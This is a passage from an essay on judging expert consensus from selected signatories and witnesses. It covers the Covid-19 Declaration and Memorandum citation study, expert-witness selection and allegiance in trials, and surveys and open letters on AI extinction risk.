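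Supporters of the Memorandum often said that very few scientists with strong credentials backed the Declaration. In *Citation impact and social media visibility* (*BMJ Open*, 2022), the Stanford epidemiologist John Ioannidis compared the Declaration's 47 original signatories with the Memorandum's 34 to test whether the Declaration was a minority view among experts. He counted people as top-cited if they were in the top 2 percent of their own field, or among the top 100,000 scientists overall, on an index that combines six measures of citation.

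| | Declaration | Memorandum |
|---|---|---|
| Original signatories | 47 | 34 |
| Top-cited over their career | 20 (43%) | 11 (32%) |
| Top-cited in 2019 | 19 (40%) | 14 (41%) |
| Top-cited on either measure | 21 (45%) | 15 (44%) |
| Top-cited in a random sample of 30 later and original signers | 5 | 3 |
| Had a personal Twitter account in April 2021 | 19 (40%) | 34 (100%) |
| Median number of followers | 0 | 31,600 |
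| More than 50,000 followers | 3 | 10 |

Ioannidis writes that the percentage of top-cited scientists was modestly higher for the Declaration, but that the difference could be due to chance. The American Institute for Economic Research (AIER), which had hosted the Declaration's launch, repeated the first part. The Declaration's percentage was higher only for citations over whole careers. For 2019 alone, the Memorandum was very slightly ahead, and on the combined measure the two groups were almost identical.

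He concludes that many stellar scientists supported each document, and that the Memorandum's larger Twitter following may have made it seem like the dominant view.

### Kardashians and conflicts

Most critics went for the paper's use of the Kardashian index, named after the television celebrity Kim Kardashian. It divides a scientist's Twitter followers by the number one would expect from their citations:

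*K* = followers / (43.3 × *C*^0.32), where *C* is the scientist's total citations.

Someone with 10,000 citations should have about 825 followers. If they had 50,000 instead, their index would be about 61. Anyone above 5 counts as a "Science Kardashian". Signatories with more than 50,000 followers scored between 363 and 2,569, and most of them had signed the Memorandum.

David Gorski, a medical blogger who writes as Orac, calls it a fatal flaw that the index was a joke, invented to mock scientists obsessed with citation counts (Orac, 2022). Science-Based Medicine, which he edits, also says that Ioannidis weaponised it against the Memorandum's signatories. *The epidemiologists and the Kardashians* (2022), published on Statistical Modeling, Causal Inference, and Social Science, treats the episode more gently, as a story about how hard it is to introduce satire into scientific discussion.

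Ioannidis concedes much of this in the paper. He says that the cut-off of 5 is out of date because Twitter has grown so much, that the pandemic sharply raised everyone's scores, and that follower counts can't measure excellence. Dropping the index would not change his citation results or the raw follower counts on which he bases his explanation of the Memorandum's reputation.

That explanation is the weaker part of the paper. Ioannidis had no follower counts from before the pandemic, so he can't tell whether fame on Twitter made the Memorandum look dominant or prominence in the pandemic brought its authors followers. Rochelle Walensky, one of the most-followed, had become director of the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention three months before he counted. The Memorandum may also have looked dominant because most experts agreed with it, but he didn't survey experts about their views.

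Skepchick's *COVID Lockdowns* (2022) criticizes Ioannidis for comparing the signatories' eminence instead of the results in countries with and without real lockdowns. A policy's results are better evidence about it than its supporters' fame. But countries also differed in age, crowding, wealth and luck, and Ioannidis was answering people who had brought up credentials themselves. His 21 top-cited signatories refute the claim that only cranks supported the Declaration, just as Russell's name was enough to refute the same claim about AI risk.

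Ioannidis was not neutral. Orac, an opponent, calls him a booster of the Declaration and an unrelenting foe of anything like lockdowns. Ioannidis had in fact publicly questioned lockdowns since March 2020, and had worked on a Covid-19 antibody study with Jay Bhattacharya, one of the Declaration's three authors. In the paper he complains that critics vilified the Declaration's supporters, and suggests that the Memorandum's leaders may have had more conflicts of interest. As with Fisher's fee, this is a reason to check his work, and much of it is easy to check because the signatories and the citation data are public. His choice of words, such as "modestly higher", warrants more suspicion than his counts.

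### A lopsided result and a near tie

The citation data don't contradict the belief that a vast majority of knowledgeable scientists supported the Memorandum, though Ioannidis says they "clearly contradicted" it. His database draws on about 8 million authors, and 2 percent of those is 160,000 people. The two documents' original signatories included 36 of them, or about one in 4,400.

If 10,000 top-cited scientists worked in relevant fields and only 10 percent of them favoured the Declaration, its organisers would still have had 1,000 people to choose from. Their 21 names, like Dan's ten, are therefore almost no evidence of how common the view was.

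The original signatories were also much more eminent than the people who signed later. When Ioannidis left them out of the random samples, he found 3 top-cited scientists among 26 signatories of the Declaration and 2 among 27 of the Memorandum. Both groups of organisers had evidently chosen eminent people to put first, as Milgrom's salesman does with his best few items, so it is not surprising if the two sides look equally eminent.

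Anderegg's result is more informative because the lists of doubters could have included more prolific climate researchers if more of them had doubted. Organisers had been collecting doubting scientists for 17 years and had good reason to want prolific ones. Their combined lists still included only 93 people with at least 20 climate papers, and five of the 200 most published climate researchers. This is like Ruth writing to the 20 best-known programmers and finding two doubters.

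A gap in credentials is evidence only to the extent that the study's method could have produced a different one. Petersen's citation gap was much wider than Anderegg's, but choosing the most-cited scientists guaranteed it.

Because the two sides nearly tied, anyone who rejected the Declaration only because they thought its supporters were nobodies needs another reason. Ioannidis could have given them one by running a survey, since his database of top-cited scientists was an almost ready-made list of people to ask. If he had picked names at random from the relevant fields and got 400 answers, he could have estimated the share on each side to within about five percentage points, provided that people who answered were like those who didn't.

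### Which fields should count

Some critics said that Anderegg's team should have included only specialists in detection and attribution, who work out whether the climate has changed and what caused it. The team replied that this would greatly shrink the convinced group but leave almost nobody in the unconvinced group. They also thought the restriction unreasonable, because much of the best evidence comes from the physics of the greenhouse effect, which scientists understood long before attribution studies began. It is reassuring that the result gets stronger when the definition of an expert is stricter.

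For Covid-19, the choice of fields matters more. Nine fields, including epidemiology, immunology and public health, had top-cited scientists on both sides. Another 17 appeared only among the Declaration's signatories, and four, including virology, only among the Memorandum's. Ioannidis ranked people within their own fields, so a leading meteorologist counts for as much as a leading epidemiologist. The Declaration's 17 fields include meteorology, geography and gastroenterology, which have little to do with how a respiratory virus spreads. They also include statistics, paediatrics and applied ethics, which are more relevant to deciding how to respond to it.

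Neither economics nor education is among the 30 fields, although lockdowns closed businesses and schools. Anyone judging the two strategies as a whole would also have needed expertise from outside those fields. A commentary from the Council on Foreign Relations makes a similar complaint about a climate policy dispute, saying that scientists on both sides relied on authority earned in their own fields instead of arguing carefully in others. It singles out a claim of "very clear evidence" for decades of economic growth, and says the people who made that claim would never accept such weak evidence in climate science.

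### When the question is partly about values

Anderegg's question, whether humans have caused much of the recent warming, has a true answer that doesn't depend on what anyone wants. What governments should have done in October 2020 depends partly on questions of the same kind, such as whether a country could protect its old people while the virus spread among the young, and how soon vaccines would arrive. The Memorandum correctly predicted that vaccines would arrive within months, and their early arrival made it more worthwhile to delay infections. But that was one forecast, and many people who had followed the vaccine trials would have made the same one.

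Other parts have no such answer. Suppose two epidemiologists agree that closing schools for a term would prevent 500 deaths, mostly among people over 80, and make a million children miss a term of lessons. They can still disagree about whether to close the schools, and having fewer citations would not show that either of them is wrong. Epidemiologists know more than other people about how many deaths a closure would prevent, but not about how to weigh those deaths against the missed lessons.

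A signature on either statement mixes the two kinds of judgement. Someone may have signed the Declaration because she thought focused protection would work, or because she thought lockdowns were wrong even if they saved lives. The climate statements had some of the same problem. The four that Anderegg's team used to identify convinced researchers also recommended policies, so a scientist who accepted the evidence but disliked the policies might not have signed.

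A survey could separate the questions by asking epidemiologists how many people would die by the following spring under each strategy, and asking economists and education researchers how much each would harm the economy and education. If the experts' estimates were close, most of the remaining disagreement would be about values, and a government would have no reason to settle it by counting how many professors supported each strategy.

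## Expert witnesses chosen by the parties

An American jury usually hears only from the experts the two sides call, because in an adversarial system each side finds and presents its own evidence, and a judge or jury decides between them. A government deciding whether to close schools can instead survey epidemiologists first.

Lawyers have much more choice among experts than among eyewitnesses, though Goldman compares the two. Few people see a crime, so a lawyer who dislikes what an eyewitness says can rarely find another one, but he can consult a different toxicologist if he dislikes what the first one says.

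### The first expert and the twentieth

Suppose a woman sues a factory because she believes its solvent damaged her nerves, and 95 percent of toxicologists would agree with her. If each side's lawyer asks toxicologists at random, hers will probably find a supporter on the first try, while the factory's will need 20 tries on average. Each side then calls one toxicologist with a doctorate and a university post, so the number of experts on each side doesn't reflect how opinion is divided in the field.

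| Share of toxicologists who would support the woman | Average number her lawyer must ask | Average number the factory's lawyer must ask | What the jury sees |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2 | 2 | One on each side |
| 80% | 1.25 | 5 | One on each side |
| 95% | 1.05 | 20 | One on each side |
| 99% | 1.01 | 100 | One on each side |

The jury sees one toxicologist on each side no matter how toxicologists as a whole are divided, so the two witnesses tell it nothing about that division. The legal scholar Christopher Robertson, in *The Problem of Biased Experts, and Blinding as a Solution*, points out that having one witness on each side overrepresents the minority view.

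The same thing happens with laboratory tests. In *Expert Mining and Required Disclosure*, the legal scholar Jonah Gelbach (2014) imagines a lawsuit over whether soil is contaminated. The test falsely reports contamination in clean soil 5 percent of the time and misses contamination 25 percent of the time. If the soil is clean and the plaintiff pays 15 experts to run one test each, there is a 54 percent chance that at least one will report contamination. If the soil is contaminated, the defendant needs only three experts for a 58 percent chance of at least one clean result, and ten for a 94 percent chance. The defendant needs fewer experts because the test misses contamination more often than it falsely reports it.

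American federal rules make it much easier to catch one expert who runs a test 15 times than a lawyer who hires 15 experts to run it once each. An expert who testifies must give the other side a written report with the data she considered, and they can question her before trial. If she repeated the test until she got the answer she wanted, the judge can exclude her evidence. But the other side ordinarily can't question experts who were only consulted, so the lawyer can call the one expert whose result helps and keep the other 14 reports private.

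When experts estimate an amount of money, the jury can split the difference, but this works only if both sides searched equally hard. Suppose that accountants' honest estimates of the woman's losses follow a bell curve with a mean of $10 million and a standard deviation of $2 million. If each side asks 20 accountants and calls the most helpful one, the jury will hear estimates of about $13.7 million and $6.3 million, and the midpoint will be right. If the woman can afford to ask only one, the jury will hear estimates of about $10 million and $6.3 million, and the midpoint will be about $1.9 million too low. According to Harvard IQSS's *Experts and Trials II*, both sides keep searching because the evidence would look lopsided if one side called a representative expert and the other an extreme one.

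### Posner's disclosure rule

In 1999, the American federal judge Richard Posner proposed that lawyers who call an expert should have to name every expert they had previously approached. If one side hired the first expert it interviewed and the other hired the twentieth, he thought the jury could reasonably infer that the second side had the weaker case.

If the lawyers choose at random, the numbers strongly support him. Suppose the jury learns that the woman's lawyer found a supportive toxicologist on the first try and the factory's lawyer found one on the 20th. That result is about 38,000 times as likely if 95 percent of toxicologists would support the woman as it is if half would.

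Robertson objects that lawyers seldom choose at random. They can predict an expert's opinion from her publications, earlier cases and what other lawyers say about her. He cites a study of physicians who frequently testify about brain and nerve injuries at birth, in which only 21 percent came close to dividing their work evenly between plaintiffs and defendants. Interviewing a new expert also takes hours of her time and the lawyer's. A competent lawyer therefore tries to pick a favourable expert on the first attempt.

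If both lawyers do this, each can truthfully say that they asked only one toxicologist. A juror who assumed they had chosen at random would take these disclosures as evidence that toxicologists are evenly divided, when they are not. With random choice, both lawyers would be about five times as likely to find a supporter on the first attempt if toxicologists were evenly divided as if 95 percent supported the woman.

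Schachtman Law's *Law Reviews and Altered States of Reality*, a legal blog post, objects that lawyers have good reasons to interview several experts. An expert may lack time, mumble, or turn out to be a close friend of the opposing witness. If jurors held every interview against the client, careful lawyers would do worse than those who went straight to an expert who always gives the answer they want.

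Gelbach's version of the rule partly meets this objection. It counts only experts whom a party has hired, and a judge could read their reports privately. If all the experts had reached the same conclusion, the judge could stop the other side from bringing up their number. Gelbach also suggests making the unused reports available for cross-examination. A juror would learn much more from hearing that 19 of the factory's 20 toxicologists had blamed the solvent than from hearing only how many the factory had hired.

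More basically, the blog objects that the number of experts has nothing to do with who is right. It cites the pamphlet "100 Authors against Einstein", to which Einstein supposedly replied that if he were wrong, one would have been enough. It argues that a client shouldn't suffer because his lawyer happened to consult the hundred authors before reaching Einstein.

Einstein's remark is a good answer to people who can check the physics, but a jury that can't check it has to decide whether the twentieth expert is more likely to be an Einstein or just someone willing to testify. The pamphlet is also a poor comparison for the 19 experts who disappointed a lawyer, because its editors chose contributors who opposed Einstein, while the lawyer hoped each of the 19 would agree with him.

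### Why disclosure may not stop the search

Robertson suggested that lawyers would stop searching if they had to disclose the unfavourable opinions too. Gelbach shows that this isn't always true. Suppose a soil test gives a false alarm 5 percent of the time and misses contamination 20 percent of the time, and the jury starts by thinking contamination and clean soil equally likely. The plaintiff's first test finds nothing. He pays for a second, which finds contamination, and discloses both.

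One of the tests must be wrong. Missed contamination is four times as common as a false alarm, so the clean result is the more likely mistake. The chance of getting one result of each kind is proportional to 0.8 × 0.2 if the soil is contaminated and 0.05 × 0.95 if it is clean. The probability of contamination is therefore

0.16 / (0.16 + 0.0475) = 77 percent.

The plaintiff is better off than before he paid for either test, so he may have good reason to order the second one.

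Robertson replies that few kinds of expert evidence have known error rates like these. For example, nobody has a table showing how often doctors wrongly say that a colleague was careless. Robertson seems right about most opinions, but where the error rates are known, the second test gives the jury useful information, and the harm comes from hiding tests.

A court could end the search for a favorable expert by admitting only the first expert each party hired. A party that called nobody would then appear to have received an unfavorable opinion. But the rule would also penalize a party whose first expert simply wrote a bad report. Gelbach doubts that excluding later experts would clearly be better than disclosure alone, because the later experts' opinions may help the jury.

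### Does an expert change her mind to suit the client?

The experts described so far were honest, and the lawyers did nothing to change their opinions. But experts may also shift towards the side that hires them, which psychologists call adversarial allegiance. This shift is hard to distinguish from selection in real trials, because an expert who favours the prosecution may have done so before the prosecution hired her.

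Neal (2016), in *Are Forensic Experts Already Biased before Adversarial Legal Parties Hire Them?*, found that experts sometimes decide for themselves which side they will work for. Neal surveyed American forensic psychologists, who assess people for the courts, about cases in which the defendant could face the death penalty. Of the 206 whose answers she analysed, 140 would work for the defence, the prosecution or the court. Another 18 would work for the defence, or for the defence and the court, but not for the prosecution. None would work for the prosecution but not the defence. Six would work only for the court, and 42 would take no such cases.

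The 18 psychologists who would work only for the defence were much more opposed to the death penalty than the 140 who would work for either side, averaging 2.04 against 3.33 on a scale where 9 is the strongest support. But most psychologists would work for either side, so the average among everyone willing to work for the defence was about 3.18, only 0.15 below the average among those willing to work for the prosecution. Psychologists' refusals would therefore create little difference between the two sides' experts, unless lawyers also searched for people with strong opinions.

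To isolate the effect of allegiance, Daniel Murrie, Marcus Boccaccini and two colleagues ran an experiment, *Are Forensic Experts Biased by the Side That Retained Them?* (2013). According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Forensic Experts May Be Biased By the Side That Retains Them*, they offered 118 experienced forensic psychologists and psychiatrists a two-day workshop in exchange for some paid consulting. They then paid 108 experts to assess sex offenders from case files. The researchers assigned each expert at random to the prosecution or the defence and gave everyone the same four files. The experts met a real lawyer and believed that they were working for their assigned side on real cases.

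The experts scored each offender on two instruments. The Psychopathy Checklist-Revised (PCL-R) requires a clinician to judge traits associated with psychopathy. The Static-99R is a more standardised tool for estimating how likely a man is to commit another sexual or violent offence. Experts who thought they were working for the prosecution tended to give higher scores than those who thought they were working for the defence.

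The largest difference was 0.85 standard deviations. If the scores followed a bell curve, a randomly chosen prosecution expert would have outscored a randomly chosen defence expert about 73 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent if the side made no difference. But most differences were smaller. *Psychologists' scoring of forensic tools depends on which side they believe has hired them* (2013) reports that the effect was clear in three of the four cases on the PCL-R, but statistically significant in only one of the four on the Static-99R. The researchers excluded four participants who had become suspicious.

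Random assignment makes this strong evidence of allegiance, though some experts showed no bias. The experiment had no group working for a neutral court, so it can't show whether the prosecution's experts scored too high, the defence's too low, or both. It also can't show how much the gap in scores would affect real verdicts. Experts in a real case expect cross-examination, which may restrain them, but they also spend much longer with the lawyers, which may make them more partisan.

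Most of the experts probably didn't notice any pull toward the side that hired them. Murrie and Boccaccini (2014), in *(Un)Reliability in Forensic Mental Health Evaluations*, write that follow-up surveys found experts were aware of allegiance in general but often didn't recognize their own. Participants tended to attribute the bias to other kinds of experts, according to Pacific Standard's *Bias in the Court*. An expert's sincere assurance that her client hasn't influenced her is therefore weak evidence of her impartiality.

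Later experiments have had mixed results. Otzipka and Volbert (2026), in *The analysis of competing hypotheses and expert witness testimony*, gave 159 German psychologists and psychology students a summary of a child sexual abuse case. They told each participant that they were working for the defence, the court or the accessory prosecution, which takes part alongside the public prosecutor. The groups didn't differ significantly in how credible they found the child's statement, but those working for the defence put more emphasis on evidence against it than those working for the accessory prosecution.

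The participants earned only a voucher worth five or seven euros, so they had less reason to feel loyal than a well-paid expert would. Otzipka and Volbert had planned for 206 participants but couldn't find enough people with the necessary knowledge, so the study was more likely to miss a small effect. Half the participants used a structured method, comparing every piece of evidence with several rival explanations, but it made no significant difference to their ratings or to the evidence they emphasised.

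Allegiance may depend on how much room the evidence leaves for judgement. Palo Alto University's *Adversarial Allegiance May Be More Likely When Evidence Is Flawed* describes an experiment on police interviews with children, some of which were highly suggestive. Despite its title, it reports that allegiance may be more likely when the evidence isn't blatantly flawed. This fits the larger effect on the PCL-R, where experts had more freedom to interpret what they read.

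### What courts can do about it

Selection and allegiance need different remedies. Disclosing how many experts a lawyer asked does not stop the expert she hired from favoring her client. Even if a court chose experts at random, they might still favor the side paying them if they were told which side it was.

| Remedy | Does it deal with selection? | Does it deal with allegiance? | What is known about results |
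|---|---|---|---|
| Naming the experts approached | Partly, unless lawyers can predict opinions | No | The case for it is theoretical |
| An expert appointed by the court | Yes, if the court's own choice is fair | Largely, since neither side hires the expert | American judges rarely use it |
| An expert who doesn't know who is asking | Yes, if someone chooses the expert at random | Yes, unless the expert can guess | Mock jurors found such experts more credible |
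| Questioning both experts together | No | Perhaps | Little good evidence |
| The Frye and Daubert tests | Only by excluding some experts | No | They screen methods, not the way lawyers choose experts |

**Court-appointed experts.** Federal judges can appoint an expert under Rule 706 of the Federal Rules of Evidence, and in Germany courts normally choose the experts. Posner recommended that judges appoint experts and sometimes did so himself. The economist J. Gregory Sidak, one of his appointees, argues in *Court-Appointed Neutral Economic Experts* (2013) that more judges should do the same. Few do, and Posner complained about this in an article discussed by Litigation and Trial.

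The usual objection to court-appointed experts is that a judge can't tell who is neutral. Posner suggested letting the two sides' experts agree on a third, as parties often do when choosing arbitrators. The court could also let both sides strike names from a list, as Terry did for the 1964 smoking committee. Neither method works well in a field with two entrenched camps. Posner's example was antitrust economics, where equally respectable scholars might consistently favour plaintiffs or defendants, and there might be no neutral expert to appoint.

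A single appointee also carries a risk that two opposing witnesses don't. If the court picks one toxicologist at random from a field split 95 to 5, the jury has a 1 in 20 chance of hearing only the minority view, from someone it has good reason to trust. If it picks three, the chance that most hold the minority view falls to about 1 in 140.

Under Robertson's plan, a party can ask an intermediary for an expert. The intermediary picks one, perhaps at random from a list of competent people, and doesn't tell the expert which side is asking. If the opinion is unfavourable, the party may keep it secret and hire an ordinary expert instead. If the party uses a favourable opinion, it must also disclose any other opinions it got this way on the same question.

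A party's freedom to withhold an unfavourable opinion doesn't by itself make a favourable one weaker evidence. Suppose these experts are right 80 percent of the time. A party with a good case has an 80 percent chance of a favourable opinion at the first attempt, and a party with a bad case has a 20 percent chance, so a favourable opinion has a likelihood ratio of 4. The ratio would fall only if the party could secretly try again after an unfavourable opinion.

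Robertson's plan is voluntary, and parties could still hire whomever they liked. Schachtman Law misreads it as taking the choice of experts away from them completely. A better objection is that the party still writes the question and supplies the documents. It could leave out an awkward medical record, and the expert might guess from the file who had sent it. The other side would need to see what the expert had received.

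Robertson cites laboratory experiments he published with David Yokum in 2012, in which people acting as jurors found blinded experts more credible and gave better results to parties who used them. That would give parties a reason to adopt the plan, but it doesn't show that verdicts would be more accurate, because accuracy depends on how good the experts are.

Some Australian courts question both sides' experts together and have them discuss their differences, a practice lawyers call hot-tubbing. An expert may be less willing to exaggerate in front of a colleague who can correct her immediately, and the discussion may show that the two disagree less than their reports suggested. But the judge or jury still hears one expert from each side, whether the field is split evenly or 95 to 5.

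The psychologist Margaret Kovera and her colleagues ran three studies of whether joint testimony reduces experts' allegiance to their own side, helps jurors, or changes how lawyers hire experts. Kovera's *Expert Evidence* describes the data as collected but still under analysis.

Courts also screen expert evidence before a jury hears it. Under the test from *Frye v. United States* (1923), which some American states still use, a scientific method must have gained general acceptance in its field. In *Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals* (1993), the US Supreme Court told federal judges to consider reliability more broadly. They may ask whether anyone has tested the method, whether other scientists have reviewed it, how often it goes wrong, and whether the field accepts it.

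Under the Frye test, the judge considers how much of a reference class accepts the method, so much depends on which class the judge chooses. People who earn their living from a technique may all accept it while other scientists doubt it. Daubert gives the judge more to consider, but some fields can't supply the information. Robertson says that fingerprint examiners largely resisted measuring their error rates and preferred to claim infallibility, although research had found the same examiner reaching different conclusions about the same prints when the background information changed.

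Both tests can exclude a toxicologist who uses a worthless method. If the factory's twentieth toxicologist uses ordinary methods and reaches an unusual conclusion, she may well pass, and the jury won't learn about the other 19.

### Do audiences allow for selection?

Selection would do less harm if jurors and readers took it into account. In 2016 the psychologist Derek Koehler tested whether they do, in *Can Journalistic "False Balance" Distort Public Perception of Consensus in Expert Opinion?* He told participants how many experts on a panel took each side of various issues. The experts largely agreed on some issues and were divided on others. Some participants saw only these counts, while others also read a comment from one expert on each side.

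The comments gave no evidence of how the panel was divided beyond what the counts already showed. Yet participants who read them distinguished less clearly between the issues on which experts agreed and those on which they didn't. They also thought the experts agreed less overall, and were less likely to say that the experts agreed enough on the lopsided issues to guide government policy.

You could partly defend these readers, because a forceful comment might show how strongly the experts disagree, which a count doesn't. But with only one comment from each side, the readers had little basis for judging how strongly the whole panel felt. Jurors are usually worse off, since they hear from the two experts at length and never see a count.

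The economist Benjamin Enke studied a more general version of the problem in *What You See Is All There Is* (2020). His participants had to estimate the average of several numbers but saw only a selected subset. Many simply averaged the numbers they saw.

A simplified version shows the mistake. Six people each hold one of the numbers 50, 70, 90, 110, 130 and 150, possibly with repeats, and you want to estimate the average of the numbers they hold. Only those with a number above 100 may speak, and you hear 110, 130 and 150, which average 130. But the three who said nothing must each hold 50, 70 or 90, so your best guess for each is 70, and your estimate for all six should be 100.

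Enke's further experiments suggested that many people made the mistake because the missing numbers never came to mind, not because they tried to correct for them and miscalculated. The mistake was also more common when the problem required harder calculations, so jurors already struggling to follow two toxicologists may be more prone to it.

Unlike the participants in these studies, jurors in a trial can discuss the evidence with one another, and lawyers have good reason to remind them that the other side is paying its expert. But Koehler's participants made mistakes even with the counts in front of them, so a jury might also give too little weight to being told that the factory had asked 20 toxicologists. Hearing several of the other 19 explain why they blamed the solvent might influence jurors more. Researchers could compare the two approaches by showing two groups of mock jurors the same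 trial, with only the count in one version and the additional testimony in the other.

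## AI risk since 2023: signatures, prize winners and surveys

Readers of an open letter learn only that many experts signed the same text, whereas a jury hears a few experts at length. The Statement on AI Risk, published in May 2023, is a single sentence saying that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be "a global priority" alongside other large risks such as pandemics and nuclear war.

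More than 300 AI scientists signed it, according to *But experts don't all agree about the risks!*, a page on the website for *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. In that 2025 book, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that building superhuman AI with anything like present methods would kill everyone. Like the names on Alexander's 2015 list, the signatures refute the claim that no serious person believes in the danger, but they don't show how common the belief is. In 2023, the research group AI Impacts found contact details for about 20,000 people who had published at six leading AI venues, according to its *FAQ*. Three hundred people would be 1.5 percent of that group. Like the figure for Dan's five names, this is only a minimum.

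It is even harder to find a denominator for all the signatures. *AI Experts on Catastrophe Scenarios*, from If Anyone Builds It, lists signatories including an inventor of public-key cryptography, the founder of an AI company and a specialist in AI governance, and no single profession includes all three. At least six signatories had also appeared on the lists that Alexander and MIRI drew up in 2015 and 2017, so adding the lists together counts them more than once.

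People with very different beliefs could sign the sentence honestly. Bengio put the chance of catastrophe at around 20 percent in 2023, while Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, put it above 80 percent. Shane Legg had said in 2011 that it was maybe 5 percent, maybe 50, and that he didn't think anybody had a good estimate. Someone who thought the chance was 1 percent could also have signed, because even that risk of extinction would be worth a lot of effort to reduce.

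Andrew Ng, one of the sceptics Naam had quoted in 2015, replied to the Statement a week later in *Existential Risk?* (2023). He said he respected Bengio and Hinton but struggled to see how AI could pose any meaningful risk of extinction. He then gave a counter-list of four commentators who had also objected. Two thought the fear distracts people from harms AI already does, and a third compared it to old panics about novels, lifts and cars. The fourth, the computer scientist Chris Manning, said that a "large, quiet majority" of the AI community doesn't share the views of the people who talk about extinction.

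Manning was appealing to people who hadn't spoken, as the defenders of the Dissent from Darwinism do. But his claim can be checked against a survey that AI Impacts ran a few months later. Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues (2025), in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, report that 68 percent of the researchers who answered thought good outcomes from advanced AI more likely than bad ones. More than half also thought people's concerns about AI came largely or almost entirely from misunderstanding the research. Yet 58 percent gave at least a 5 percent chance to extremely bad outcomes, such as human extinction. If these answers are typical, Manning was right that most researchers were optimistic, but wrong if he meant that most saw no serious danger.

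### Two of the three Turing Award winners

Hinton, Bengio and Yann LeCun shared the 2018 Turing Award, the highest honour in computing, for research that led to modern AI. *If Anyone Builds It* points out that Hinton and Bengio speak openly about the dangers of superintelligence, while LeCun openly dismisses those dangers.

This is better evidence than a list of two worried scientists, because nobody could leave LeCun out. Suppose again that either 5 or 50 percent of such people are worried, and that somebody chose this class before looking at its members' opinions. The chance that exactly two of the three are worried is 37.5 percent if the share is 50 percent, and 0.7 percent if it is 5 percent. The result favours 50 percent over 5 percent by about 53 to 1. But a sample of three shows little more than that worry isn't rare. By the usual statistical test, two out of three is compatible with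 any share from about 9 to 99 percent.

But somebody chose the class, and probably knew what its members thought. The same website describes Hinton, Bengio and Ilya Sutskever as the three most highly cited scientists in AI, and all three signed the Statement. Changing the honour from a prize to a citation count therefore raises the score from two out of three to three out of three. If there were ten such trios to choose from, and the writer would have used any with at least two worried members, the ratio would fall from 53 to about 14. It would fall further if the three had influenced one another, which is likely among scientists who have worked together for decades.

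The website also stretches the comparison by treating two people out of three as two thirds of a profession's elite. It describes a hypothetical in which physicists grow nuclear bombs without understanding them, and "two-thirds of the most-decorated scientists" warn about it.

### Hinton's two estimates

Hinton has given different figures for the chance that AI wipes us out. In 2024 he said he thought it was more than 50 percent. *Does AI pose an existential risk?* (Snoswell, Shafiabady and colleagues, 2025) quotes him as saying 10 to 20 percent within the next three decades.

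The thirty-year limit may explain some of the gap. But *If Anyone Builds It* calls the higher figure his "independent personal assessment", which suggests that he adjusted the lower one somewhat to allow for people who disagree with him. If he did, averaging the lower figure with those people's estimates counts their opinions twice.

Suppose Hinton's own estimate is 50 percent and a sceptical colleague's is 2 percent. The average is 26 percent. But if Hinton has already lowered his figure to 15 percent out of respect for his colleague, the average is 8.5 percent, and the colleague's opinion has about 86 percent of the weight instead of half.

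Economists who followed one another could have made agreement among the 364 look stronger than it was. When Hinton defers to his critics, he makes the disagreement look smaller than it is. Neither habit is dishonest. If you could ask only Hinton, you would want the figure that takes other people's knowledge into account, but if you are going to ask everyone, you want each person's own view and can do the averaging yourself.

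A writer who wants to alarm people can quote Hinton's "more than 50 percent", while one who wants to sound moderate can quote his "10 to 20" just as accurately.

### Small panels and insiders

The article that quotes Hinton's lower figure comes from The Conversation, a website where academics write for the public. Its editors asked five experts whether AI poses an existential risk, and three said no. So two of the three Turing Award winners are worried, compared with two of the five experts on this panel. Both results would be ordinary if half of all experts were worried, so the difference needs no explanation.

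The editors printed answers from both sides, which is fairer than listing only people who agree. But they chose the five panellists, perhaps to get a lively mixture, and asked a question that invites a yes or a no. A panellist who put the chance at 3 percent could reasonably have answered either way.

News outlets presented many more selected experts in September 2026, after Jacob Coxon resigned from the AI company Anthropic. The L.A. Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026) reports his claim that AI developers sincerely think it could kill everyone before the decade ends. His former colleague Evan Hubinger put the chance of human extinction from AI within the next decade above 10 percent. The newspaper's summary changed the period to "this decade", which shortens it from ten years to about four. Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse?* (2026) promptly followed with nine experts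 who warned that AI could kill us all very soon.

Coxon made a claim about what a whole group believes. He had worked at both OpenAI and Anthropic, so he was well placed to hear what colleagues said in private, but frightened people probably talk to each other more than to anyone else. The nonprofit Palisade Research then released interviews with 12 current and former employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. One put the chance of extinction at about 50 percent. Another put it at 10 percent or more, and called that absurdly high.

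According to SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*, Palisade found its interviewees through its own contacts. It acknowledged that people with something to say were more likely to agree and that members of safety teams are overrepresented. When the article was published, Palisade had recorded 22 interviews and released 12. The interviews are worth watching for the reasons people give, but they can't show what share of the laboratories' staff is worried.

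Skeptics could cite an insider just as easily. CityNews' *A look at AI doomsday scenarios* (2026) quotes Juan Andrés Guerrero-Saade, a cybersecurity researcher who sits on OpenAI's Frontier Risk Council. He says the doomsday arguments are unsound, and that they appeal to AI companies because they help recruit a certain kind of person.

### Asking the whole field

People on both sides of the debate have tried surveying opinion instead of listing names. Müller and Bostrom (2016), in *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, surveyed experts in 2012 and 2013 to find out how opinion was distributed, since some people feared superintelligent AI and others called it science fiction. The median respondent gave machines an even chance of reaching a high level of intelligence by 2040 to 2050, and a nine in ten chance by 2075. Oren Etzioni, another of Naam's sceptics, ran his own poll in 2016.

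AI Impacts has surveyed AI researchers four times. It took the latest survey in December 2024 but did not publish the results until September 2026. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026) reports that AI Impacts sent invitations to 19,874 email addresses of researchers who had published at the six venues in 2023. It got 2,052 answers, a response rate of 10 percent, and analysed 1,580 after removing people it had invited by mistake.

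For the main question, researchers estimated the probability that future AI advances will cause human extinction "or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The median answer was 10 percent and the mean was 18.3 percent. Across three versions of the question, 51 percent of researchers put the chance at 10 percent or more, and 26 percent put it at 25 percent or more.

A team at University College London (UCL) reached what looks like the opposite conclusion. It asked over 4,000 AI researchers in more than 90 countries, "What worries you most about AI?" The question was open-ended, and the team sorted the answers by hand. Karanam reports in *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* that only 3 percent named existential risk.

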